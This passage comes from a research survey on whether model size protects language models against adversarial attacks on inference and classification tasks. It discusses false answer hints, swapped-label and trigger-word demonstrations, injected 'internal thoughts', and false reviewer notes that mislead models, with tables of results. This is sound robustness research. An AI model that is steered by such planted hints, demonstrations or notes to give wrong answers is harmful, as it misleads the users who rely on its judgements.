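If an edit changes the correct label but the study still scores answers against the original one, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If a study kept such edits at the rate people found among the candidates for AdvGLUE, a model that always answered correctly would show an attack success rate of 20–30%, while a model that ignored the edits would show a rate of zero. If larger models are better at noticing small changes of meaning, failing to check whether edits change the label makes them look weaker than they are.

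### Labels that people dispute

Some labels are doubtful before anyone edits the pair. The ChaosNLI dataset measures this doubt. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as containing about 1,500 items each from SNLI, MNLI and αNLI, with every item labelled by 100 crowdworkers. In αNLI, the task is to pick the more likely of two explanations for a pair of events.

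Madaan and colleagues replaced the original labels with the choice that got the most votes. This changed 32% of the labels in the MNLI part, 25% in the SNLI part and 11% in the αNLI part. These items are much harder than the datasets they come from, so the shares don't apply to MNLI or SNLI as a whole. The table shows how the accuracy of six models moved:

| Model | MNLI, original labels | MNLI, majority labels | SNLI, original labels | SNLI, majority labels |
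|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 51.0% | 55.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 67.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 53.2% | 49.5% | 48.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0% | 51.5% | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2% | 67.0% | 64.9% | 67.8% |

The apparent benefit of model size depends on which labels are used. On MNLI, the 70B model leads the 8B model by 8 points with the original labels and by almost 17 with the majority labels. Switching to the majority labels shrinks the 405B model's lead over the 70B model from 6 points to 2 on MNLI but widens it from 4 points to 9 on SNLI. Nobody attacked these models, so changing the labels alone produced shifts as large as many of the drops that attack papers report.

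The 405B model was often close to fully accurate on pairs whose label people agreed on, and became less accurate as people disagreed more. The 8B model showed this pattern less clearly. Attacks on pairs with strong agreement are therefore the most informative, because a changed answer on those pairs is much more likely to be a mistake. Chen and colleagues note that people disagree more often over whether a pair is neutral than over whether it is an entailment or a contradiction, so a change between entailment and contradiction is usually better evidence of damage than a change to or from neutral.

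Another option is to drop the single correct label and compare the model's probabilities $P$ with the shares of people's votes $Q$. One measure that Chen and colleagues use is the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x} |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The pair about "Sorry but that's how it is" received 48 votes for entailment, 40 for contradiction and 12 for neutral. Suppose a model gives these labels probabilities of 0.45, 0.43 and 0.12 before an attack and 0.43, 0.45 and 0.12 after it. The predicted label changes from entailment to contradiction, so the attack counts as a complete success, but the distance between the model's probabilities and people's judgements only rises from 0.03 to 0.05.

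Collecting 100 votes for every attacked pair would be expensive, and language models can replace only some of them. On ChaosNLI pairs from MNLI, the average distance between GPT-4o's probabilities and the crowd's votes was 0.289. It fell to 0.226 when Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o four human labels per pair, along with explanations GPT-4o had written for those labels. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, found that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers were worse than comparable chat models at predicting how opinion would split on highly disputed items. They tested hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers, so the result may not carry over to NLI.

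### Test pairs in the training data

A model trained on the test pairs may have memorized their labels, which inflates its accuracy on the unedited pairs. The drop in accuracy after an edit then overstates the damage, because part of it comes from the model no longer being able to use the memorized labels. If the training data include a published set of labeled attacks, such as ANLI, the model looks more robust than it is.

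Madaan and colleagues tested whether overlap between test and training data raised the scores of two Llama-style models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch. For each test item, they measured the share of tokens that belonged to an eight-token sequence also found in the training data. They then compared accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on the items that had little or no overlap. Large parts of MNLI and SNLI overlapped with the training data, probably because their premises come from public texts, but this barely raised the scores.

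The finding is reassuring mainly for the 70B model. The 8B model never rose above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI, so it had no above-chance score that overlap with the training data could have inflated. Nearly all of ANLI overlapped with the training data, which left too few clean items for a useful comparison. The check also can't rule out that companies trained other models on the test sets.

### What a fair comparison of sizes needs

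A comparison that isolates the effect of size has to meet several conditions:

- The models belong to one family and share their training data and later tuning, so that they differ mainly in their number of parameters.
- The attacker searches for weak points in each model separately.
- Every model faces the same budget, or the study reports success at several budgets.
- People check the edited pairs and remove those whose label has changed or is in dispute.
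- The study gives accuracy both before and after the attack, preferably for each label.

The measurement also needs enough sentence pairs. Zhu and colleagues used 200 per dataset for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

The Qwen3.5 comparison meets more of these conditions than most. Its three models share an architecture and a tuning recipe, and Lu and colleagues report each class's accuracy before and after the attack. The attack doesn't alter the posts, so their correct labels stay the same, although people may dispute some of those labels. But all three models received the same misleading reasons, drafted by GPT-5.1, so nobody searched for the arguments that would work best against each size.

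## Why inference ability may protect a model

There are at least three reasons to expect a model that infers well to be hard to fool. First, edits that preserve the meaning of a text should give the model little reason to change its answer. Second, a capable model may know enough to reject a false claim that an attacker slips into the prompt. Third, there is a mathematical argument that larger models are less sensitive to tampering in general. But a large model may get NLI pairs right by recalling facts without comparing the two texts, in which case its accuracy would be a poor guide to how it handles an attack.

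### The gap between labels

A model gives each label a score and answers with the highest. Write $z_y(x)$ for the score of the correct label on input $x$, and $z_k(x)$ for the score of any other label $k$. The margin is the gap between the correct label and its closest rival:

$$M(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k(x)$$

The model's answer is right as long as $M$ is positive, so an attacker must lower $M$ by at least its starting value, $M(x)$, to make the answer wrong. If no single edit can lower $M$ by more than $s$, the attacker needs at least $M(x)/s$ edits.

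Language models usually turn scores into probabilities so that $M$ equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct label's probability to its rival's. In the invented attack on the guitar pair, entailment started at 0.90 and neutral at 0.07, a margin of 2.55. The table shows that attack and adds two more invented models. Both start more confident, with 0.98 for entailment and 0.015 for neutral, but in one of them every edit moves the margin twice as far.

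| Margin | Original model | Surer model | Surer model, twice as sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 2.55 | 4.18 | 4.18 |
| After "apparatus" replaces "instrument" | 0.19 | 1.82 | −0.54 |
| After "performing" replaces "playing" | −0.37 | 1.26 | Already wrong |

The more confident model gives the same answer after both edits. But the attacker can still replace "man" or look for a more damaging verb, and any further drop of more than 1.26 would change the answer. With a wider margin, the attacker therefore needs more edits and queries, but the attack is still possible.

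The last column shows why confidence alone does not protect a model. Doubling all of a model's scores would make it look much more confident, but each edit would also move the margin twice as far, so the attacker would need the same number of edits as before.

Inference ability should help mainly by making $s$ small for edits that preserve the correct label. Replacing "crowded" with "busy" should barely change the scores, while replacing "an instrument" with "a violin" in the hypothesis should change them a lot, because the correct label changes. A model whose scores barely changed under any edit would resist every label-preserving attack, but it would also keep its old answer when an edit changed the correct label. Attack papers rarely report margins, so the evidence for this argument is mostly indirect.

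### Checking a claim against what the model knows

An attacker can also leave the question unchanged and add false information. In *Too Big to Fool*, Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. They took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the models wrote out no reasoning first. A model has grounds to reject a false hint about why magnets stick to refrigerator doors only if it has learned the correct explanation.

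They compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. The nine benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), common sense (PIQA, HellaSwag, CommonSenseQA), science (ARC, SciQ, GPQA), mathematics (MathQA) and popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). None of them is a standard NLI dataset.

This table gives the relative drop in accuracy, worked out from the rounded accuracies in the paper's appendix. The first figure in each cell is for the smaller model and the second for the larger:

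| Benchmark | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | Phi-3, mini and medium | Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 19% / 4% | 50% / 6% | 7% / 4% | 23% / 7% |
| ARC | 63% / 29% | 94% / 52% | 40% / 28% | 62% / 40% |
| MMLU | 79% / 29% | 95% / 64% | 60% / 46% | 58% / 49% |
| CommonSenseQA | 77% / 37% | 100% / 80% | 51% / 39% | 75% / 49% |
| PIQA | 91% / 50% | 75% / 69% | 77% / 60% | 73% / 70% |
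| TruthfulQA | 86% / 51% | 97% / 56% | 83% / 79% | 91% / 69% |
| HellaSwag | 97% / 95% | 100% / 100% | 86% / 32% | 95% / 85% |
| GPQA | 100% / 93% | 100% / 86% | 97% / 91% | 94% / 97% |
| MathQA | 79% / 100% | 71% / 95% | 93% / 71% | 100% / 92% |
| **Average of the nine** | 77% / 54% | 87% / 68% | 66% / 50% | 75% / 62% |
| LogiQA2 | 47% / 55% | 75% / 92% | 32% / 44% | 62% / 68% |

The larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy in 32 of the 36 comparisons on the nine benchmarks. Lucky guesses explain little of this difference. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among four options, lucky guesses would make up about 16% of the smaller Llama's right answers on MMLU and 7% of the larger one's. Even if the hint overturned every lucky guess, that would account for only 9 points of the 50-point difference between the shares of accuracy the two models lost.

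The trend reverses in all four families on LogiQA2, which appears in the appendix but not in the paper's list of nine. The reversal matters here because LogiQA2, whose questions are about what follows from a short passage, is the closest of the ten to NLI. The larger Llama fell from 71% to 32%, and the smaller one from 55% to 29%.

Samsami and colleagues also gave the models true hints, to check that the larger ones weren't ignoring hints. On eight of the nine benchmarks, every model scored at least 92% with a true hint. On MMLU, for example, the larger Llama scored 82% with no hint, 99% with a true one and 58% with a false one, so it clearly used hints. On LogiQA2, however, the smaller model in every family used true hints less than the larger one did. The smaller Llama scored 87% and the larger one 98%. The smaller models may therefore have looked resistant to false hints on LogiQA2 because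 they sometimes ignored hints, whether true or false. The same thing probably happened on MathQA, where the smaller Llama scored 87% with true hints and the larger one 100%.

In another control, the prompt told the models to pick a wrong answer, so low accuracy meant they had followed the instruction. The larger Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from 82% to 18%, and the smaller one's from 68% to 43%. Larger models generally followed the instruction better, but the Gemma models were an exception. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC rose from 58% to 69% with this prompt.

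The last control tested whether larger models had memorized the benchmarks. With the question removed and only the options shown, almost every model still beat the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. A model that had never seen MMLU also stayed above chance, as did a Llama 3.1 8B deliberately trained on the test questions. This shows that models can guess some answers from the options alone. It does little to rule out memorization as the source of resistance, because the control didn't measure how those two models respond to a false hint.

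In one example from the paper, the larger model appears to check the hint. The question asked for the result of a simple Python operation, and the hint gave the wrong number. When allowed to write freely, the larger Llama rejected the hint and worked out the answer, while the smaller one described the operation correctly but still chose the hinted option.

But the main results can be explained without any checking. Suppose a hint adds a fixed amount to the score of the option it names. A model that strongly preferred another option would keep its answer, and a model with no preference would follow the hint. True hints would then raise accuracy, and false hints would lower it most where the model knows least. The results look much like this. The drops were small on SciQ, where most of the models started above 90%, and almost total on GPQA, where none scored above 42%. Larger models may resist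 because they know more of the answers, which is a good reason to use them for factual questions but a weaker reason to use them for NLI.

In NLI, the model has to accept the premise even when it is false, so checking the premise against general knowledge can produce the wrong label. A bare hint is also easier to dismiss than one that comes with an argument. In the moderation study by Lu and colleagues, the false reviewer's note gave a reason, and the larger Qwen3.5 models lost more accuracy than the smaller ones.

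### Capacity and the theorem in *Bigger Is Safer*

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, argue that capacity protects a model in itself. Their theorem concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from demonstrations in the prompt. The attacker may shift the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to $\rho$. (The measure is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the effort needed to reshape one distribution into another.) The theorem limits the worst expected error $\mathcal{R}_\rho$ that such a shift can cause:

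$$\mathcal{R}_\rho - \mathcal{L}_0 \;\le\; a\rho\sqrt{d/m} \;+\; b\rho^2/\sqrt{N} \;+\; \text{a remainder of order } 1/N$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the error without an attack, $d$ is the number of input features, $N$ is the number of demonstrations, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Capacity is $m$, the dimension of each attention head, which is the length of the lists of numbers the model compares when it relates one part of the prompt to another. Since a larger $m$ shrinks the first term on the right, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the largest tolerable shift grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, so a model with four times the capacity would tolerate at least twice the shift.

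The assumptions are far from a language model reading sentences:

- The model has a single layer of linear attention, without the nonlinear steps of a real transformer.
- Every task is linear regression, $y = x^\top\beta + \text{noise}$, with the coefficients $\beta$ drawn from a normal distribution.
- Training has found the best possible parameters, at which point the model computes ridge regression, a standard way to fit a line while keeping its coefficients small.

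Even on these terms, the link to size is weaker than the title suggests. The proof requires larger models to be less sensitive to changes in $\beta$, much as the margin argument requires a small $s$. But the lemma it relies on limits sensitivity to roughly $1/(1+\lambda/N)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the ridge penalty, and this bound doesn't include $m$. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ comes from a separate assumption about how sensitivity scales. Zhang and colleagues checked their derivations with a proof assistant, but that can't show that the assumption holds for real models.

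The theorem's guarantee can grow like $\sqrt{m}$ only while the term $\rho^2/\sqrt{N}$ is small. That term doesn't shrink as $m$ grows, so it eventually caps the shift that a model is guaranteed to tolerate, however large the model is.

Zhang and colleagues then tested 21 real models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. The models classified texts as safe or unsafe after seeing a few demonstrations, some of which had the wrong label. The safe radius is the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stays above 70%. These are results with four demonstrations:

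| Model | Accuracy with correct demonstrations | Safe radius |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 0.5B | 84% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 1.5B | 97% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 3B | 100% | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 98% | 0.57 |
| Cerebras-GPT 111M | 74% | 0.13 |
| Cerebras-GPT 256M | 85% | 0.27 |
| Cerebras-GPT 590M | 92% | 0.30 |
| Cerebras-GPT 1.3B | 88% | 0.20 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96% | 0.31 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 71% | 0.22 |

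The largest model in each family is less robust than a smaller one. With eight demonstrations, Qwen 7B fell further behind, to 0.47, while the 3B model stayed at 0.59. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to depth, because the 3B model has 36 layers and the 7B model has 28. But depth can't explain the Cerebras result, where the 1.3B model has 24 layers and did worse than the 590M model, which has 12 layers and the same head dimension. They attribute this to diminishing returns from depth, but diminishing returns would only make the gain smaller, and robustness fell.

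Accuracy with correct demonstrations fits the results better than size does. In all three families, the largest model was also less accurate than the smaller model that beat it. Accuracy and safe radius had a correlation of 0.90 across the 21 models. Some of that correlation is automatic, since a model that starts below 70% accuracy is already below the threshold. The BLOOM and OPT models all started below it, and their radii were near zero.

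The higher radii raise another doubt about what the test measures. If half the labels are wrong in a task with two labels, the demonstrations carry no information on average about which label is right. A model that still scores above 70% must be using what it learned in training about safe and unsafe texts. That knowledge helps here because the labels have their usual meanings, but it wouldn't help with a task the model had to learn from the prompt. It's also unclear how some radii came out above 0.5, since the paper reports flipping at most half the labels.

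### Recall mistaken for inference

In the hint test and the flipped-label test, a model could resist by knowing the answer beforehand. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, found that such knowledge is a weakness in NLI. They used Levy/Holt, a dataset of pairs of short statements about the same two things, such as "Google bought YouTube" and "Google owns YouTube". In the part they used, entailment holds in only one direction. They first asked LLaMA 65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 540B whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown without a premise, and then gave them the NLI task.

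One experiment replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one to break the link between premise and hypothesis. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. A manual check found that about 87% of the new pairs were clearly not entailments. The models were still about twice as likely to answer "entailment" if they had judged the hypothesis true when shown it alone. GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for 41% of the pairs whose hypothesis it had judged true and 19% of the rest. Telling it to ignore whether the statements were true only lowered these figures to 39% and 18%.

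McKenna and colleagues also kept the verbs and changed the names, which preserves the label. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", just as "Helsinki exports tons of apples" entails "Helsinki exports apples". GPT-3.5 recognized 92% of entailments with the original names, 76% with placeholders such as "location X" and "food Y", 67% with rare real names, and 55% with real names that appear often in text. The drop may be largest for common names because the model has memorized more about them. LLaMA and PaLM also recognized far fewer entailments once the names changed.

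A later test by several of the same researchers gave even starker results. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, ran GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 3 70B on the same dataset without demonstrations. In the table, a belief is the model's own verdict on the hypothesis alone. It agrees with the label if the model calls the hypothesis true and the pair is an entailment, or if neither is the case. On this scale, 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect:

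| Model | Belief agrees with label | Belief disagrees | Agrees, names hidden | Disagrees, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM 540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.0 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.1 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 2.4 |

The left half is weaker evidence than it looks that the models recall and don't infer. A model can't look up a fact about "location X", so if recall were the whole explanation, hiding the names should close most of the gap. It did for LLaMA and PaLM, but for the two models that Liu and colleagues tested, the gap shrank only from about 82 points to 69 and from 81 to 68. The pairs in the two groups must therefore differ in some other way that also affects the models. The lack of demonstrations probably made the results worse, since McKenna and colleagues found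 that all three of their models did much worse without them.

The effect also varies with the dataset. On the original RTE pairs, PaLM scored 87.1 when belief and label agreed and 83.4 when they didn't, while GPT-3.5 fell from 84.6 to 47.5. PaLM was the largest of the three models and the least affected, but the models also differ in their training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. A brief check on GPT-4 found substantial drops too. McKenna and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models' success remains unexplained after these controls and might come from real inference.

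One candidate for the other difference between the groups is word frequency. General verbs such as "talk" tend to be more common than specific ones such as "whisper", and unless there is a negation, the specific statement entails the general one. A model could therefore do quite well by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more common verb. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, divided Levy/Holt into pairs where the rule gives the right label and pairs where it gives the wrong one. They tested models before and after fine-tuning on another set of entailments, and scored them by the area under a curve (AUC), on which higher is better:

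| Model | Rule right | Rule wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | −12.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | −13.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 85.2 | 62.5 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 85.3 | 69.7 | −15.6 |

The 70B model is about 10 points more accurate than the 8B model on the pairs that fit the rule and 9 points more accurate on those that don't, so it depends on the shortcut about as much as the 8B model does. Fine-tuning raised the 8B model's accuracy to match the 70B model's on the pairs that fit the rule but barely raised it on the others, so most of its apparent gain in inference ability came from the shortcut.

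Word-substitution attacks often replace a common word with a rarer one of similar meaning. If the change is in the hypothesis, a model that relies on frequency should lose some of its margin even when the label stays the same. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this prediction, because they sorted existing pairs without attacking any.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Larger models have usually learned more facts, infer better and get more elaborate training, so comparing a small model with a large one can't show which of these protects a model from attack. An experiment would have to vary them separately. The controls by McKenna and colleagues supply most of the test material. Each premise-hypothesis pair would appear once with familiar names and once with invented ones. The hypothesis would use a rarer verb than the premise in as many entailments as it uses a more common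 one. Accuracy on the unattacked pairs with invented names would measure inference ability with little help from recalled facts or word frequency.

If the attacks also met the conditions for a fair comparison of sizes, these comparisons would be the most informative:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference in resistance would point to |
|---|---|---|
| A small model and a large one from the same family, the large one taken from earlier in its training | Accuracy on unattacked pairs with invented names | Size |
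| Two copies of one model, of which one gets extra training on inference | Size and all earlier training | Inference ability |
| One model on familiar names and on invented ones | The model and the inference required | Knowledge of facts |
| A base model and its instruction-tuned version | Size and training on plain text | Later training |

The most direct test of whether inference ability protects a model would compare two copies of it. One would train on labeled inference examples and the other on the same sentences without the labels, so that the two differ only in what they learned about entailment. The examples would need invented names and balanced word frequencies, or the training might only strengthen a shortcut, as the fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B did. If the copy trained with labels then resisted new edits better, and still changed its answer when an edit changed the correct label,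 inference ability would be the most likely cause.

Training after pretraining can make a large difference even when model size stays the same. In the flipped-label test, the base version of Qwen2.5 0.5B had a safe radius of zero, while the instruction-tuned version had a safe radius of 0.37. That difference is larger than the one between the instruction-tuned 0.5B and 3B models.

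## Attacks that depend on the model understanding them

A misspelt word can mislead a model that barely understands the sentence around it, but a false argument works only on a model that understands it. Similarly, mislabelled examples can teach the wrong task only to a model that learns from examples. More capable models might therefore be more vulnerable to these last two attacks. Larger models were easier to mislead in some studies and harder in others.

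### Solved examples with swapped labels

Demonstrations show a model what its task is, so an attacker who controls them can show it a different task. Here is an invented prompt in which the attacker has swapped RTE's two labels:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label shown |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is riding a horse. | A woman is riding an animal. | Not entailment |
| Two dogs are asleep. | Two dogs are running. | Entailment |
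| A man is playing a guitar on a crowded street. | A man is playing an instrument. | (for the model to fill in) |

The correct label is "entailment", which a model predicts if the examples don't affect it. If it learns from them, it predicts "not entailment", which counts as an error because the test pairs keep their original labels.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this test on six tasks, including RTE, with 16 examples of each label. As they swapped more of the labels, the accuracy of small models hardly changed, while that of large models fell far below chance. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was tuned to follow instructions, averaged 90.3% with correct examples and 22.5% with every label swapped. Reversing every answer it gave with correct examples would have scored 9.7%. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models, which share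 their training data and differ only in size, fell as low as 31%.

The evidence on RTE is more limited. Wei and colleagues report that many of the model families showed the same pattern on it, but they couldn't test PaLM with 32 examples because the prompts were too long. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored at chance on RTE even with correct examples, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

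The small models probably resist false examples because they learn little from any examples, rather than because they have good judgement. In a second test, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so that a model could do the task only by learning from the examples. On RTE, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored around chance, and the one with 540 billion scored well above it.

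However, swapped labels lowered the accuracy of small models too on one of the six tasks, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, so the effect has no strict size threshold. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels.

### Why accurate models might switch sooner

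Following the swapped labels can be a sensible reading of the prompt, because a user who labels 32 pairs in a row the "wrong" way may well mean something unusual by the labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) treats this behaviour as consistent with Bayesian learning, in which a model revises an initial expectation as evidence comes in.

An idealised calculation shows how better inference could speed up the switch. Suppose a model judges each example pair correctly with probability $a$, and the attacker has swapped a fraction $f$ of the $n$ labels. Whenever a label contradicts the model's own judgement, the model has evidence that the labels are reversed. Whenever the label agrees, it has evidence that they aren't. On average, the examples change the log odds that the labels are reversed by

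$$n\,(2f-1)(2a-1)\,\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Suppose a model initially puts the odds against a label reversal at a million to one, and the attacker swaps every label. If the model is 90% accurate, about eight examples are enough to make a reversal more likely than not. At 60% accuracy, it takes about 170, because the model is wrong about the pairs so often that its disagreement with a label is only weak evidence of a reversal. With 32 examples, the accurate model would switch to the reversed labels and the weak one would not, although both follow the same rule.

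The formula also helps reconcile these results with the flipped-label test in *Bigger Is Safer*, where more accurate models tolerated more false labels. That test swapped at most half the labels. When $f$ is one half, the expression is zero, so the examples on average do not favor the reversed task. An accurate model can then rely on what it already knows.

Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened PaLM's reliance on the usual meanings of labels. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version tuned on many tasks phrased as instructions, and found that no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance, even when every label was swapped. Flan-PaLM was also better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", so its resistance to swapped labels wasn't a failure to learn from examples.

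Instruction tuning may not protect a model from bad demonstrations in general. In *How Trustworthy are Open-Source LLMs?*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023) added an invented "internal thought" to the solved example. In their NLI version, the thought is that the model is encouraged to always output "yes". Across eight kinds of test, most of them unrelated to NLI, larger models could be more vulnerable and instruction-tuned models tended to be, although safety training helped. A plausible reason for the opposite effects of instruction tuning is that the invented thought is close to an instruction, while swapped labels contain none.

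### Correct examples with distracting words

Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, leave the labels correct and add a word or so to each example. They assume an attacker who publishes a model with the examples built in, can compute its gradients, and wants it to always give one answer, such as "positive" for film reviews. The search resembles the one for universal triggers, except that each example can get its own words and each round tests a random selection of the candidates.

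The search can select words such as "NULL" and "Remove". A model can't learn a different task from these words, and it doesn't need to understand them to be misled. In one example with LLaMA-7B, Zhou and colleagues found that the model gave the added words the largest attention weights and paid less attention to the review it was supposed to judge.

They compared two sizes from each of two families on film reviews, not on NLI. The table gives accuracy on negative reviews from SST-2, with two demonstrations and then with eight. A second attack, which only adds typos to the demonstrations, is included for comparison:

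| Model | Clean demonstrations | Typos | Optimised words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 38.6% / 76.4% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| OPT 6.7B | 87.8% / 93.0% | 80.8% / 89.4% | 0% / 0.2% |
| LLaMA 7B | 86.3% / 92.4% | 77.8% / 8.8% | 0.4% / 0% |
| LLaMA 13B | 76.4% / 90.0% | 72.2% / 87.6% | 37.8% / 0% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that smaller models are much easier to attack. The results with typos support this, especially with eight demonstrations, where both larger models kept nearly all their accuracy and both smaller ones lost almost all of theirs. But the attack with optimised words succeeded against both OPT models at every setting, and LLaMA 13B's advantage shrank from 37 points with two demonstrations to nothing with eight. Each extra demonstration gives the attacker another place to add a word. Size therefore seems to have provided some resistance to a weak attack and very little to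 a strong one. The smallest model's result is also hard to interpret, because with two clean demonstrations it already labelled most negative reviews positive.

Newer training may matter as much as size here. With two demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B kept 73.4% accuracy on the negative reviews under the optimised attack, about twice that of the older, larger LLaMA 13B, but with eight demonstrations its accuracy also fell to zero.

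Adding clean examples can partly restore accuracy. Placing a few of them before four altered ones raised LLaMA 13B's accuracy on the negative reviews from 13.4% to 68.4%, but placing them afterwards had no effect. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy recovered about equally in either order.

### A reviewer who disagrees

Larger models did worse in Lu and colleagues' study of hate-speech moderation, where the attacker supplies a false reviewer's note. The model first labels a post, then sees the post again with its own label and the note, and answers again. Every note says that a "trained human annotator" chose the opposite label. Some notes also give a reason specific to the post, a general rule for what counts as hateful, or both.

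The contents of the note make a large difference. These are accuracies on the first dataset:

| Model | No note | Label only | Label and reason | Label and rule | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 80.5% | 71.3% | 72.2% | 63.4% |
| Claude 4.5 | 85.6% | 41.8% | 49.1% | 38.3% | 37.6% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% | 74.2% | 47.0% | 67.3% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 52.2% | 29.5% | 38.6% | 22.3% |
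| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% | 24.2% | 6.1% | 11.7% | 4.2% |

Gemma largely ignored a bare disagreement but gave way when the note included a reason, so its errors depended on the content of the reason. Claude 4.5 gave way to the bare disagreement and did slightly better when the note included a reason, perhaps because a bad reason gave it something to reject. Accuracy on the task is a poor guide to how far a model defers, since GPT-5.1 and Claude were almost equally accurate without a note, but the bare disagreement lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by about 3 points and Claude's by 44.

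Among the three Qwen3.5 models, which all received the full note, the larger models were more accurate before the attack and less accurate after it. The smallest model's tendency to answer "hateful" accounts for much of its score, so the other two make a better comparison. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 67% of its accuracy on the first dataset and 76% on the second, while the 9-billion-parameter model lost 75% and 82%. The difference is consistent but modest, and it comes from one pair of models.

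Deferring to a reviewer is often right. Lu and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B and Gemma notes of the same form that argued for the *correct* label. Averaged over both models, both datasets and all four kinds of note, the correct notes raised accuracy by 14.8 percentage points and the false ones lowered it by 26.5. A model that ignored every note would be immune to the attack but would lose the benefit of honest reviewers. Lu and colleagues didn't run this control on the Qwen3.5 models, so it's unclear whether the 9-billion-parameter model is more susceptible to false notes in particular or more responsive to all reviewers' notes.

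After the full note, telling the model to set the annotator's opinion aside brought Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the first dataset back up from 22% to 44%, but raised Gemma's by only about 2 points.

### Fallacious arguments

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, got the opposite result on size. Their benchmark, LoFa, has 1,952 factual questions and about ten misleading arguments for each, one for every type of fallacy tested. For example, the most abundant element in the Earth's crust is oxygen, but the arguments for that question favor silicon. One is that sand is mostly silicon dioxide, so silicon must dominate the crust. Language models wrote the arguments, mixing real and invented facts.

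The model first answers the question, and the test continues only if its answer is correct. The model then sees the false claim without any argument, and the test ends if it accepts the claim. Finally, the model sees up to three arguments that use the same fallacy and answers the question again after each one.

Let $V$ be the set of cases that reach the third step. After the $k$-th argument, let $C_k$ be the cases in which the model is still right and $U_k$ those in which it says it is unsure. The score, called logical fallacy resistance, is

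$$\mathrm{LFR@}k = \frac{|V \cap (C_k \cup U_k)|}{|V|}$$

If 80 of 100 questions reach the third step and the model avoids the wrong answer on 60 of them through all three arguments, its LFR@3 is 75%. This is generous, because a model that moves from the right answer to uncertainty still counts as resisting. The score also leaves out every case in which a bare false claim was enough to mislead the model, although those cases are the most like the reviewer's bare disagreement.

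The average LFR@3 for Llama 3.1 rose with size, from 59.75% at 8 billion parameters to 70.38% at 70 billion and 77.17% at 405 billion. The first figure should be about 61.8%. The paper gives the 8B model's average for red herrings as 48.81%, but its scores on the four question sets average 68.81%. The table uses the corrected value:

| Fallacy | What the argument does | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
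| Equivocation | Shifts between two senses of a word | 26.4% | 20.3% | 29.4% |
| Straw man | Distorts the opposing view and refutes that | 43.6% | 45.4% | 57.1% |
| False dilemma | Pretends there are only two options | 56.5% | 69.3% | 73.9% |
| Appeal to authority | Cites an authority in place of evidence | 58.5% | 71.6% | 80.1% |
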